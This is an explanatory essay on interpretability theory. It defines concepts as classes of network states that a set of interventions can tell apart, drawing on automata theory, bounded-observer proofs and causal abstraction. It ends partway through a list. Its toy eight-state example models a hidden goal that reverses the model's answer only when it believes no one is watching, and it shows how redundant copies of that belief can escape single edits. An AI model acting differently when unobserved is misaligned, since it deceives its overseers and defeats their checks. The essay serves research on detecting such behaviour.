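# How the interventions an analyst can make determine which concepts are found in a neural network

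## Defining a concept by what interventions can tell apart

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its activations, from the list the previous layer produced. Training determines how each layer computes its list, but nobody specifies what the numbers mean. Interpretability researchers try to recover those meanings. They ask which concepts a trained network uses, such as the topic of a text or a decision to refuse a request, and where in the computation those concepts are represented.

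One proposal defines concepts by experiment. An analyst stops the network partway through and takes two different lists of activations. The lists count as the same concept if nothing the analyst could do from that point on would make them lead to different results. Whether they count as the same therefore depends on what the analyst is able to do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does.

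### States, interventions and signatures

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, uses a network simple enough to help define the terms. An input *X* produces a first layer of activations *H₁*, which produces a second layer *H₂*, which produces the output *Y*. The network contains no randomness, so the input and any change to the computation together determine every later value.

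An *internal state* is the set of values that a chosen part of the network has at one moment of its computation. For example, if the chosen part is *H₁*, which holds 500 numbers, an internal state is a list of 500 numbers. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the network's computation or input, after which the rest runs as usual. The analyst might set one neuron in *H₂* to zero, replace the function that a group of units computes, or copy an activation from one run into another. If the copied activation comes from a run on a different input, researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. Changing nothing also counts as an intervention, so ordinary behaviour doesn't need separate treatment.

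The *repertoire*, written *I*, is the set of interventions the analyst can make. The *readout* is whatever the analyst records after an intervention. For a language model, it might be the next token (a word or piece of a word) or the probabilities the model assigns to all possible next tokens. The notation *r*(*s*, *i*) means the readout when the analyst makes intervention *i* on a network in state *s*.

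This notation assumes that *s* and *i* together determine the readout. They do in the three-step chain, because the input affects the output only through *H₁*. If the analyst had chosen only half of *H₁* as the state, the readout would also depend on the other half. The analyst would then have to hold that half at stated values or take a larger part of the network as the state.

A state's *signature* is its list of readouts, one for each intervention in the repertoire. Two states are *interventionally equivalent* when their signatures match:

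*s* ~ *s′* under *I* if and only if *r*(*s*, *i*) = *r*(*s′*, *i*) for every *i* in *I*.

A single intervention with different readouts is enough to separate two states, and such an intervention is a *distinguishing intervention* for that pair.

Two states match when they have the same signature, so the relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, which makes it an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense. Each state therefore belongs to exactly one class of equivalent states, and the classes together form a *partition* of all the states. One partition *refines* another when each of its classes lies within a class of the other; the second is then a *coarsening* of the first.

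The last step of that argument requires exact equality. Suppose the analyst treats two output probabilities as equal whenever they differ by less than a *tolerance* of 0.1. Then 0.50 counts as equal to 0.58, and 0.58 as equal to 0.66, but 0.50 does not count as equal to 0.66. Equality within a tolerance is therefore not transitive, which anyone who measures a real network has to take into account.

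The concepts an analyst finds depend on both the interventions and the readout. *Coarse-Graining and Long-Range Response in Generated Systems* (2026), a mathematical paper on systems that move from state to state under a fixed set of operations, defines classes of equivalent states relative to the chosen operations and observations. Enlarging either set can separate states that were equivalent before. An analyst who switches from recording the next token to recording all the token probabilities may therefore find more classes with the same interventions.

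Such a class can be called a concept because it resembles a concept in the ordinary sense, which groups things that differ in detail but that we handle alike. The word "dog", for example, covers animals of very different sizes. Similarly, thousands of different lists of activations may fall into one class, and the rest of the network gives the same result for all of them under every intervention the analyst can try. *Ontic state recovery through prediction* (2026) fixes its set of questions before it defines any state, and it likewise does not count a difference in description alone as a difference in state.

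That has a practical side. An engineer could rewrite a layer in new coordinates, mixing every neuron with every other and undoing the mixture in the next layer. Every activation would change, and the classes would stay as they were, so long as the engineer translated the interventions as well. ("Set neuron 7 to zero" is a different intervention after the mixing.)

These classes match everyday concepts only loosely, though. A class specifies everything about the state that can affect the readouts, whereas an everyday concept such as "the user is writing in French" would usually cover many classes. Classes also don't come with names, and Joshi and colleagues note that interpretation may reveal structure for which people have no word yet.

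### What a probe finds instead

A more familiar way to look for concepts uses correlation. The analyst collects prompts, labels each one by whether the model refused, and trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from one layer's activations. If the probe predicts well, those activations contain information about refusal.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how little follows from a successful probe. The probe justifies the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. They point to cases where a probe is highly accurate, but pushing the activations along the direction it found does not reliably change behaviour. To find out whether the layer matters, an analyst has to replace its activations with a chosen value,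 leave the remaining computation intact, and see whether the rate of refusal changes. Even then, the result covers only the tested conditions and does not show that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal.

Interventional equivalence uses signatures to group states by their effects, so the analyst doesn't need to have a label in mind beforehand, as a probe requires. A probe can find a concept that the network never uses, whereas signatures can miss a concept that the network does use if it affects the readout only under conditions that no intervention in the repertoire produces. The second failure is more worrying for anyone looking for behaviour that a model shows only in special circumstances.

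(Joshi and colleagues also speak of equivalence classes, but the members of theirs are hypotheses about a model that no available interaction can tell apart. Here the members are states inside one model.)

### The idea in automata theory

The definition is decades older than interpretability research. In 1956 Edward F. Moore published a set of thought experiments on sequential machines, devices that are in one of finitely many states, change state with each input symbol, and give an output. The experimenter can only feed the machine symbols and observe its outputs, so two states differ for them only if some sequence of inputs makes the outputs differ. Moore also worked out how long such experiments need to be. *Coarse-Graining and Long-Range Response in Generated Systems* traces its construction to this viewpoint. Huffman did related work. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to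 Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, credit him with the first method for reducing a finite-state device to its smallest form, which he described in terms of relay circuits.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem is the version that bears most directly on concepts. It deals with finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) describes an automaton as a black box with a keyboard. Someone types in a question and presses a button to end it, and a light shows the answer, yes or no.

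Take strings made of the letters "a" and "b", and an automaton that should accept exactly those without two "b"s in a row. Cristopher Moore (2019), in *Automata, languages, and grammars*, uses this example to ask how much of the string so far a machine has to remember. It can forget nearly all of it. Two beginnings *u* and *v* are equivalent when, for every continuation *w*, the machine should accept *uw* exactly when it should accept *vw*. Here that leaves three classes:

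| What the machine has read | Examples | Answer if the string ends here | Answer after one more "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "bb", last letter not "b" | the empty string, a, ba | yes | yes |
| No "bb", last letter "b" | b, ab | yes | no |
| Contains "bb" | bb, abba | no | no |

The last two columns give the signatures. The beginnings stand in for internal states, and the two interventions in the repertoire are adding nothing and adding one "b". Longer continuations don't split any row further, because whether a "bb" has occurred by the end depends only on the row and what comes next. Moore's automaton for these strings has three states, one for each row.

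The theorem generalises this. If two beginnings put a machine into the same state, the machine must give the same answer for both after any shared continuation. So beginnings that some continuation separates need different states, and a machine needs at least as many states as there are classes. The classes can also serve as the states, because if *u* and *v* are equivalent, they stay equivalent when the same letter is added to both, so the current class and the next letter determine the next class. The smallest machine therefore has exactly one state per class, and any two smallest machines are identical except for the names of their states. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine can give the right answer for every string. The standard example is the set of strings with equally many "a"s and "b"s. A run of five "a"s and a run of six need different states because adding five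 "b"s balances the first but not the second, and the same argument applies to any two different lengths.

An automaton can also store more information than it needs. Straubing and Weil compare two automata that check whether a string contains "aaa". One stores the last two letters, and the other stores how many "a"s in a row it has just read. The first automaton is in different states after "bab" and after "abb". But if the same letters are added to both strings, either both will contain "aaa" or neither will. Straubing and Weil say the two states "do the same job", so they can be merged.

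In 1959, Rabin and Scott printed a result from Myhill's unpublished work, with his permission, alongside a simplified form of a theorem by Nerode, who had published *Linear automaton transformations* in 1958. Myhill's relation tests strings by adding letters both before and after them, while Nerode's adds letters only after them. The choice of test affects how many classes there are, and Rabin and Scott recommended Nerode's relation because Myhill's can produce a very large number.

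An analyst can observe and change a neural network's internal states, as well as its inputs and outputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a paper on when two systems share a computational structure, defines equivalence by a set of interventions and a set of readouts. The older definition is the special case in which the interventions are ordinary inputs and the only readout is the external output. In that case, a giant lookup table is equivalent to a mechanism that computes its answers if their outputs agree for every possible continuation, but interventions on their internal states may distinguish the two.

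Real analysts also cannot try every continuation. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for an observer with limited means, in which two histories are equivalent when every strategy available to that observer leads to the same probabilities for later observations. However, constructing a machine from the classes requires being able to follow one test with another. One-off interventions, such as zeroing a neuron and reading the output, still partition the states, but the classes are not guaranteed to form the states of a smaller machine.

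Whether trained networks have tidy classes is an empirical question. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that language models may have something like automaton states, spread over many neurons and varying with context. Its argument from automata theory is an analogy, because an automaton has a finite set of exact states by definition, while a network's activations vary continuously.

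### A network with eight states

The definitions are easier to test on a network small enough to check by hand. Its internal state consists of three bits (*t*, *g*, *n*), which gives eight possible states. The bit *t* records whether the user wants a 0 or a 1, and *g* records which of two goals the model has. No later part of the network uses *n*, which might record a detail of the prompt such as whether it ended in a full stop.

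Another variable, *m*, lies outside the state and holds the model's estimate of whether anyone is watching (1 for yes, 0 for no). It is normally 1. The output is *t* when *m* = 1 and *t* XOR *g* when *m* = 0.

XOR ("exclusive or") compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. XOR with *g* therefore leaves *t* unchanged when *g* is 0 and flips it when *g* is 1.

In the state (1, 1, 0), the user has asked for a 1, and the network outputs 1 when *m* has its normal value. If the analyst sets *m* to 0, the output becomes 1 XOR 1 = 0, the opposite of the request. In the state (1, 0, 0), the output is 1 with or without this intervention. A model with *g* = 1 therefore has a *hidden goal*, an objective that shapes its behaviour in some conditions but that ordinary use does not reveal.

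The readout here is the single output bit, and the possible interventions include setting *m* to 0 and overwriting any of the three bits in the state. A probe could recover *n* perfectly from the state, even though changing *n* never changes the output. A probe could also recover *g* perfectly if it were trained on examples labelled with the model's true goal, but an analyst who suspects a hidden goal has no such labels. Whether signatures do better depends on whether the repertoire includes a way to set *m* to 0.

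The network is a designed toy that is easier to analyze than a trained model. A trained model's state does not come already divided into *t*, *g* and *n*, and the model's estimate of whether it has an observer is unlikely to be stored in a single, separate switch.

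## Why a smaller set of interventions merges states

If an analyst of the eight-state network cannot set *m* to 0, the states (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) fall into the same class, although only (1, 1, 0) has the hidden goal. Adding that intervention splits the class. In any network, extra interventions can split classes but never merge them.

### The proof

Suppose repertoire *J* contains every intervention in repertoire *I*, and perhaps some others. Suppose also that states *s* and *s′* are equivalent under *J*.

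1. By definition, *r*(*s*, *j*) = *r*(*s′*, *j*) for every *j* in *J*.
2. Every *i* in *I* is also in *J*, so *r*(*s*, *i*) = *r*(*s′*, *i*) for every *i* in *I*.
3. Therefore *s* and *s′* are equivalent under *I*.

Each class under *J* thus lies inside a single class under *I*, so the partition under *J* refines the partition under *I*. The proof holds only if the states and the readout stay the same as interventions are added. An analyst who moves from layer 5 to layer 20 changes the states, so the result no longer applies.

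Once an intervention has separated two states, adding more interventions cannot merge them, but the next intervention may separate two states that have matched so far. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) applies this reasoning to checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. It treats different responses to an intervention as evidence against two checkpoints being in the same state, but agreement under one intervention as only local evidence that they are.

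A coarser readout also merges states. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in one state and 0.6 in another, the most likely token is "yes" in both. For any function *c* that discards part of a readout, *r*(*s*, *i*) = *r*(*s′*, *i*) implies *c*(*r*(*s*, *i*)) = *c*(*r*(*s′*, *i*)), so states that matched before still match.

Observing fewer tokens of an answer is a special case. Two states that agree on the first fifty tokens must also agree on the first five, but states that agree on the first five can diverge at token thirty.

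Real measurements are rarely exactly equal, so it helps to have the same result for distances. *Ontic state recovery through prediction* defines the distance between two states as the largest difference between their responses over the chosen set of questions, which here is the largest gap between *r*(*s*, *i*) and *r*(*s′*, *i*) over all *i* in the repertoire. The maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so adding interventions can't reduce any distance, and two states that already differ by more than the tolerance will still do so.

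Closeness within a tolerance isn't transitive, so the analyst needs a further rule for grouping states. Some rules can produce groups that don't nest, even though every distance has grown.

### The eight-state network, one intervention at a time

The network outputs *t* when *m* = 1 and *t* XOR *g* when *m* = 0. The table gives its output for each state under four interventions. In the last column, the analyst sets *m* to 0 and copies *n* into the place where the network stores *g*, so the output becomes *t* XOR *n*.

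| State (*t*, *g*, *n*) | Leave alone | Set *t* to 1 | Set *m* to 0 | Set *m* to 0 and copy *n* over *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who observes the network passively, without intervening, has only the first column of outputs and so groups the states into two classes of four, one for each value of *t*.

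Adding "set *t* to 1" still leaves the analyst with two classes, because the output is 1 in every row of the new column and so doesn't distinguish any states. An added intervention can leave the partition unchanged, though it can never make it coarser.

Setting *m* to 0 splits each class in half, giving four classes. The goal bit *g* now affects the signatures, because the output flips when *m* becomes 0 in exactly the four states where *g* = 1. The analyst needed to be able to change *m* to find this distinction, but didn't need to suspect beforehand that *g* existed.

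The last intervention gives each of the eight states its own class. It separates states that differ only in *n*, even though no later part of the unaltered network uses *n*, whatever the value of *m*. The analyst has created a new route from *n* to the output. Whether that counts as finding a concept depends on whether the classes belong to the model or to the analyst, a question discussed in a later section.

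With a one-bit output, each new intervention can at most double the number of classes, so the analyst needs at least three interventions to separate eight states. Three are enough here, because the analyst can drop "set *t* to 1" without merging any states.

The proof applies only when one repertoire contains the other. Suppose one analyst can leave the network alone or set *m* to 0, while a colleague can leave it alone or make the combined change in the last column. Both find four classes, but the first analyst's classes separate states by *t* and *g*, and the colleague's by *t* and *n*. Neither partition refines the other, and only the first would help someone looking for a hidden goal, so the number of classes is a poor way to compare repertoires. If the two analysts pool their interventions, two states are equivalent only when both analysts had found them equivalent, which gives eight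 classes.

### Edits that work only in combination

The states (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) differ only in *n*. Copying *n* over *g* doesn't separate them, because *m* is still 1 and the network outputs *t*. Setting *m* to 0 doesn't separate them either, because *g* is 0 in both. If the analyst makes both edits in the same run, the network outputs 0 for (1, 0, 1) and 1 for (1, 0, 0).

A more worrying case arises if the network instead stores two copies of its estimate of whether it is being watched, *m₁* and *m₂*, and outputs *t* XOR *g* only when both are 0. If both are 1, setting only one to 0 doesn't change the output. An analyst who tries each edit separately therefore finds the same two classes as a passive observer and may conclude that neither variable matters. Setting both to 0 in one run gives four classes. The repertoire has to list each combination of edits as a separate intervention,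 because making two edits separately doesn't show what happens when they are made together.

Trained networks have this kind of redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) studied it in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) help the model write "Mary". The intact model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the competing name. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

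To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them. They ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the main heads were missing. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that measured only the intact model and 0.5 for guessing. The probability fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so finding the backups depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of disruption.

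They also prove that in some models a dormant backup and a useless component have the same activation, small changes to either have the same effect on the output, and removing either one alone has no effect. An analyst limited to these measurements cannot distinguish the two. These results concern the classification of components, whereas signatures classify states, but both classifications depend on the interventions available.

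Their method starts from a set of main heads that earlier research had identified. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 487,344 possible sets of three. An analyst without that earlier research would struggle to try them all, even in such a small model.

The backups may not be dormant, though. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components oppose the main signal all the time, and that removing the signal merely releases this opposition. A single removal can't show which account is right, because a component that switches on and one that responds in proportion to the signal may give the same result. So they varied the signal gradually, from its normal value through neutral to its opposite. In four other language models, 68 of the 81 downstream units tested had response slopes reliably different from zero, and straight lines fitted at three strengths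 predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, at least those seven backup heads are not perfectly dormant. The combined removal is informative either way. Their experiment also shows that an analyst can enlarge a set of interventions by making the same edit at several strengths.

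### Nixon's theorem about limited observers

Anthony Nixon's preprint, *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proves the refinement result for observers with limited memory and measures how much a limited repertoire merges states. The hidden states in the preprint belong to an environment that the observer acts in. At each step the observer takes an action, the hidden state may change, and the observer receives an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state.

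The interventions are finite-state controllers, which Nixon uses as probes. A probe has a limited number of internal nodes. Its current node determines its action, or the probability of each action, and the next observation determines which node it moves to. A *stationary* probe follows the same rule whenever it returns to a node, while a *clocked* probe's rule can also depend on the step number. With one node, a deterministic stationary probe can only repeat one action, but a clocked probe can take action A at step 1 and action B at step 2.

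Nixon groups *histories*, the lists of observations so far. For a probe π and a history *h*, let *F*(π, *h*) be the probability distribution over the remaining observations, given *h*, when π chooses the actions. The distance between two histories of equal length under a family of probes Π is

*d*(*h*, *h′*) = the largest value of *W*₁(*F*(π, *h*), *F*(π, *h′*)) over all π in Π.

*W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work means the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. Two histories are equivalent when the distance between them is 0.

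In the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle in planning research, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the observer can listen or open a door. Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. After one sound from the right, that probability is 0.255. With one observation remaining, the distance between these two histories is 0.49, so an exact partition separates them, but one with a tolerance of 0.5 merges them.

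For a fixed family of probes, Nixon merges histories that are at distance 0 from each other. The result is a reduced environment with one state per class, which Nixon calls a quotient. By the main theorem, the quotient gives every probe in the family the same distribution of observations as the original environment, no other reduction of this kind has fewer classes, and the quotient is unique apart from the names of its states. For the partition alone, this follows almost directly from the definition, because any other partition that keeps distinguishable histories apart can only subdivide these classes, so it has at least as many.

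Nixon also proves that a smaller family of probes gives a coarser quotient, using the same argument about maximums as before. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) applies this to agents with different amounts of memory. Each class of the agent with more memory lies within one class of the agent with less, which gives a map from the fine classes to the coarse ones. The paper takes uniqueness and minimality from earlier work, so it doesn't independently verify them.

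### A probe that separates states by chance

One of Nixon's examples shows that a probe's behavior can matter as much as its number of nodes. The first observation is L or R, and two more actions follow, each either A or B. If the actions are A and then B, the last observation is X if the first was L and Y if it was R. Every other sequence of actions gives the observations U, U.

A deterministic stationary probe with one node must choose A twice or B twice. Both choices give U, U after either history, so no such probe separates L from R. A one-node probe that tosses a fair coin at each step chooses A and then B with probability 1/4, which gives U, X after L and U, Y after R. Otherwise it gets U, U after either history, so the distance between the histories is 1/4.

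Chance helps here only because it lets a probe without a clock change its action. A deterministic clocked probe can take action A and then B every time, which separates the histories at distance 1. Nixon proves that clocked probes never need chance to separate two histories. A randomised clocked probe produces a weighted average of what deterministic clocked probes produce, so if none of those separates the histories, the average can't either.

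The same example shows a weakness in the main theorem, because Nixon's histories leave out the actions. Suppose the observations so far are L and U, and the next action is B. The next observation will be X if the previous action was A, and U if it was B. The class of the history therefore doesn't determine what happens next, so the quotient's transitions aren't well defined, contrary to the theorem. Including the actions in the histories would remove the ambiguity. The partition is unaffected because its definition doesn't use those transitions.

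### How many classes the probes found

Nixon computed exact partitions for the Tiger problem with one-node deterministic probes. The number of steps includes those already in the history.

| Steps | Histories | Classes, stationary probes | Classes, clocked probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| 6 | 127 | 22 | 64 |
| 8 | 511 | 37 | 256 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 56 | 1,024 |

The stationary counts equal 1 + *T*(*T* + 1)/2 for *T* steps, and the clocked counts equal 2 to the power *T*. For a stationary probe that always listens, only the number of sounds from the left matters, because their order doesn't affect where the tiger is likely to be. That number has *t* + 1 possible values after *t* sounds, so there are *t* + 1 classes at that step. A clocked probe can open a door partway through, which in the standard version of the puzzle places the tiger at random again and makes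 the earlier sounds irrelevant. Order then matters, so every unfinished history gets its own class. In both cases, all the finished histories share one class because there is nothing left to observe.

So the clocked probes merge only finished histories. The same holds in Nixon's exact results for small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares and observes which quadrant it is in. These experiments confirm that more probes give finer partitions, but they provide little evidence about how much merging to expect when every useful probe is available.

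Adding more probes doesn't always reveal more classes. For Tiger with two steps, Nixon compared 147 stationary probes of up to two nodes with 1,296 clocked ones, and both families gave the same four classes. With four steps, the 147 stationary probes gave 16 classes. A well-chosen subset of five also gave all 16, while a subset of three gave 15 and a single probe gave 11. But Nixon had to compute the distances for all 147 probes to confirm that five were enough.

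Nixon also tested a coarser readout by merging the four quadrants observed in the grid worlds into north and south. The largest distance fell from 0.343 to 0.167 on a grid of nine squares, and from 0.354 to 0.175 on a grid of 25.

### From environments to activations

Much of this applies directly to activations. The refinement result requires only a set of states, a set of tests and a readout, and the result about distances requires only a way to compare readouts. Since the state and the intervention determine a network's output, the analyst can often compare two readouts without estimating probability distributions from repeated runs.

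The large gap between 56 and 1,024 classes doesn't carry over to neural networks. It arises because a probe in Nixon's setting includes the earlier actions as well as the later ones, so the same list of sounds can mean different things under two probes. If every earlier action had been to listen, the clocked probes would also yield only 56 classes. In a network, the activations already have definite values when the analyst intervenes, and the intervention affects only what happens afterwards.

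Nixon's guarantee that there are finitely many classes doesn't apply to neural networks either. The guarantee follows from having finitely many histories, but activations vary almost continuously, and a readout such as a probability can take a huge number of values.

Nixon proves that the clocked quotient preserves the expected value of anything computed from the observer's observations and actions. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the usual Tiger reward, which depends on where the tiger actually is. Classes built from a network's outputs likewise preserve whatever an analyst can compute from those outputs under the chosen interventions, but they may merge states that differ in something else the analyst cares about.

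The timing of edits matters in neural networks too. A language model generates text one token at a time, and an analyst can edit its activations at each token. Making the same edit at every token resembles using a stationary probe, and the analyst can miss a difference that appears only after one edit at an early token and a different one later.

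## Choosing which interventions to allow

An analyst specifying a repertoire of interventions has to decide where to make each edit, what value to insert, how many edits to make in one run, and what to record afterwards. Each choice lets the analyst distinguish some states but not others.

Some edits change the state itself, from *s* to *e*(*s*). The rest of the network runs as usual, so the readout depends only on *e*(*s*), and an edit that turns two states into the same state can't distinguish them. Other edits, such as setting *m* to 0 in the eight-state network, leave the state intact and change what the network does with it.

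### Where to intervene

Anyone who can use a model can change its input. Changing the input that comes before a state produces a different state, so to test a given state the analyst has to add input after it, as tokens for a language model or as further letters for an automaton. Added text can separate two states only if the model responds to some text differently in each. If the states differ only in how the model responds under an internal condition that no available text brings about, the analyst can't tell them apart this way. In the eight-state network, an analyst can find *g* by adding text if they know a prompt that makes the model represent that nobody is watching. Otherwise they have to edit *m* directly.

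Inside a layer, the analyst can edit one neuron, a *direction* (a fixed weighted combination of neurons), a *subspace* (the activations that several directions span) or the whole layer. For example, a layer might have two neurons and affect the output only through their sum. The states (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have a sum of 3. Setting the first neuron to 0 changes the sums to 1 and 2, so this edit distinguishes the two states. The direction (1, 1) carries the sum, so setting both states' components along it to the same fixed value leaves their sums equal and does not distinguish them.

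Which edit is better depends on what the analyst wants to claim. The two states differ by (1, −1), which the next layer's weights map to zero. The set of all such changes is called the *null space* of the weights. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that a change in the null space is harmless to claims about the layer's total effect, but may matter to claims about what each neuron contributes. An analyst who only cares about the sum can edit the direction, but finding out which neuron supplied it requires the neuron edit, which also gives finer classes.

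Larger edits erase more of the state. If the state is a layer's activations and the analyst replaces all of them with fixed values, all states become identical and the intervention cannot distinguish between them.

### What to put there

Zero and the mean are both fixed values, so setting a site to either one erases the site's original value, but the two edits can have different effects. Suppose a neuron's activation normally lies between 5 and 6, and a later unit responds only when that activation falls below 1. Only the zero edit triggers the later unit. Two states that differ elsewhere in the network can therefore produce different outputs under one edit and the same output under the other.

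A Stanford AI Lab post on causal explanation also lists perturbed copies of the original value and learned masks among the possible replacements. With interchange interventions, each source input defines a separate intervention, so a thousand sources give a thousand interventions at a single site. The analyst can also reverse the roles and copy part of the state under study into a fixed run. This groups states by the copied part, so all states that share it count as the same.

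Adding a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations shifts the state without erasing it. Suppose a network answers "yes" only when a particular neuron exceeds 1, and two states differ only in that neuron's value, which is 0.2 in one and 0.7 in the other. Both give "no". After the analyst adds 0.5, the values are 0.7 and 1.2, and only the second state gives "yes". Overwriting the neuron can't separate these states, because it makes them identical. The size of the shift also matters, since adding 5 would give "yes" for both. Grant and colleagues point out that some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

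### How many edits at once

An analyst who edits only one part of the network at a time merges any states whose difference appears only when two parts change together, as in the network with two copies of *m*. With one fixed edit available at each of *k* sites, the analyst has *k* + 1 possible interventions if each run allows at most one edit, and 2 to the power *k* if each run allows any combination. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, these totals are 145 and about 2 × 10⁴³.

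Making more edits in a run doesn't always separate more states, because each edit may overwrite part of the state. For example, setting *t*, *g* and *n* together in the eight-state network gives all eight states the same output. Combinations of edits are most useful when they change the surroundings of the part under study without changing the part itself.

### What to read out

Grant and colleagues built a small network that scores three classes, A, B and C, and picks the class with the highest score, with ties going to the earlier letter. One of its states gives the scores (0.25, 0.25, −1), and another gives (0.25, 0.25, −0.5). An analyst who records only the chosen class gets A both times and merges the states, while one who records all three scores separates them. This matters because a change elsewhere in the network can raise C's score enough for the second state to give C while the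 first still gives A.

A detailed readout also separates states that differ only trivially in one score. The analyst then needs a tolerance for small differences and, when measurements are noisy, a way to handle statistical error.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Many interpretability researchers write a proposed explanation as a small algorithm and test it with interventions, rather than grouping states by signature. In *causal abstraction*, the algorithm is a correct high-level description of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

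The post from Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. The network always gives the right answer, but it could compute that answer in several ways.

1. The analyst proposes that the network adds the first two numbers to get *S₁*, stores the third as *w*, and then adds *S₁* and *w*.
2. On the input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm computes *S₁* = 4 and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], it computes *S₁* = 9 and outputs 15.
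3. The analyst returns to [1, 3, 5] and replaces *S₁* = 4 with the 9 from the other run. The algorithm now outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
4. The analyst suspects that a hidden neuron, *L₃*, holds *S₁*. They run the network on [4, 5, 6], record *L₃*, and copy its value into *L₃* during a run on [1, 3, 5].
5. If the network also outputs 14, which is the right sum for neither input, it has passed one test.

A single test may fail to rule out rival explanations or to distinguish between them. If *L₃* held only the first number, the copy would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. If it held the sum of the second and third, the copy would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. Taking the value from [4, 5, 7] instead distinguishes these two explanations, because the first still predicts 12 but the second now predicts 13. The proposed algorithm still predicts 14.

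The same intervention separates states that a passive observer would put in one class because they lead to the same output. The inputs [1, 3, 5] and [4, 3, 2] both give 9, but if the algorithm is right, copying in *S₁* = 9 changes the output to 14 for the first and 11 for the second.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score badly, because it may compute the answers differently from the algorithm.

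Whether an analyst finds a concept in a network depends on which interventions are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines abstraction relative to a set of interventions on the algorithm and their counterparts in the network. The strictest version of this definition allows the analyst to set the algorithm's variables to any value. Researchers normally use an *input-restricted* version, in which the values must come from runs on actual inputs, including runs that already contain such an intervention.

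These versions can give different results, each correct for its own set of interventions. Suppose the adding network only receives digits from 0 to 9, and its last step treats any value of *S₁* above 20 as 20. Two digits add up to at most 18, so the network passes every input-restricted test, but it fails when an analyst sets *S₁* to 25.

### More interventions and more alignment maps

Real networks rarely store a variable in one neuron. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. To make an interchange intervention, the analyst converts the activations from both runs, replaces one run's coordinates for a variable with the other's, and converts the result back. *Distributed alignment search*, the standard method, keeps the network fixed and trains the map to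 make the network's outputs after these interventions match the algorithm's.

It is easy to confuse the choice of maps with the choice of interventions, because each map also determines what a swap does to the activations. They have opposite effects on whether an explanation passes. Let *V* be the class of maps the analyst may search and *I* the set of interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm passes if

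there is a map in *V* such that, for every intervention in *I*, the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Adding interventions to *I* distinguishes more states and can rule out more explanations, because the same map has to work for every intervention. The test becomes easier to pass if maps are added to *V*, since only one map in *V* has to work, and so more explanations pass.

A flexible map can also damage the partition if the analyst's repertoire includes the edits it makes possible. Any two different states, *s* and *s′*, can be separated by an edit that turns *s* into *a* and *s′* into *b*, where *a* and *b* are activations from which the network gives different outputs. A repertoire that contains every conceivable edit therefore puts every state in a class of its own, whatever the network has learned.

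### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on the map, the input-restricted test is empty. Any algorithm for a task passes for any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
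- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables and leave at least one neuron per layer unused.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

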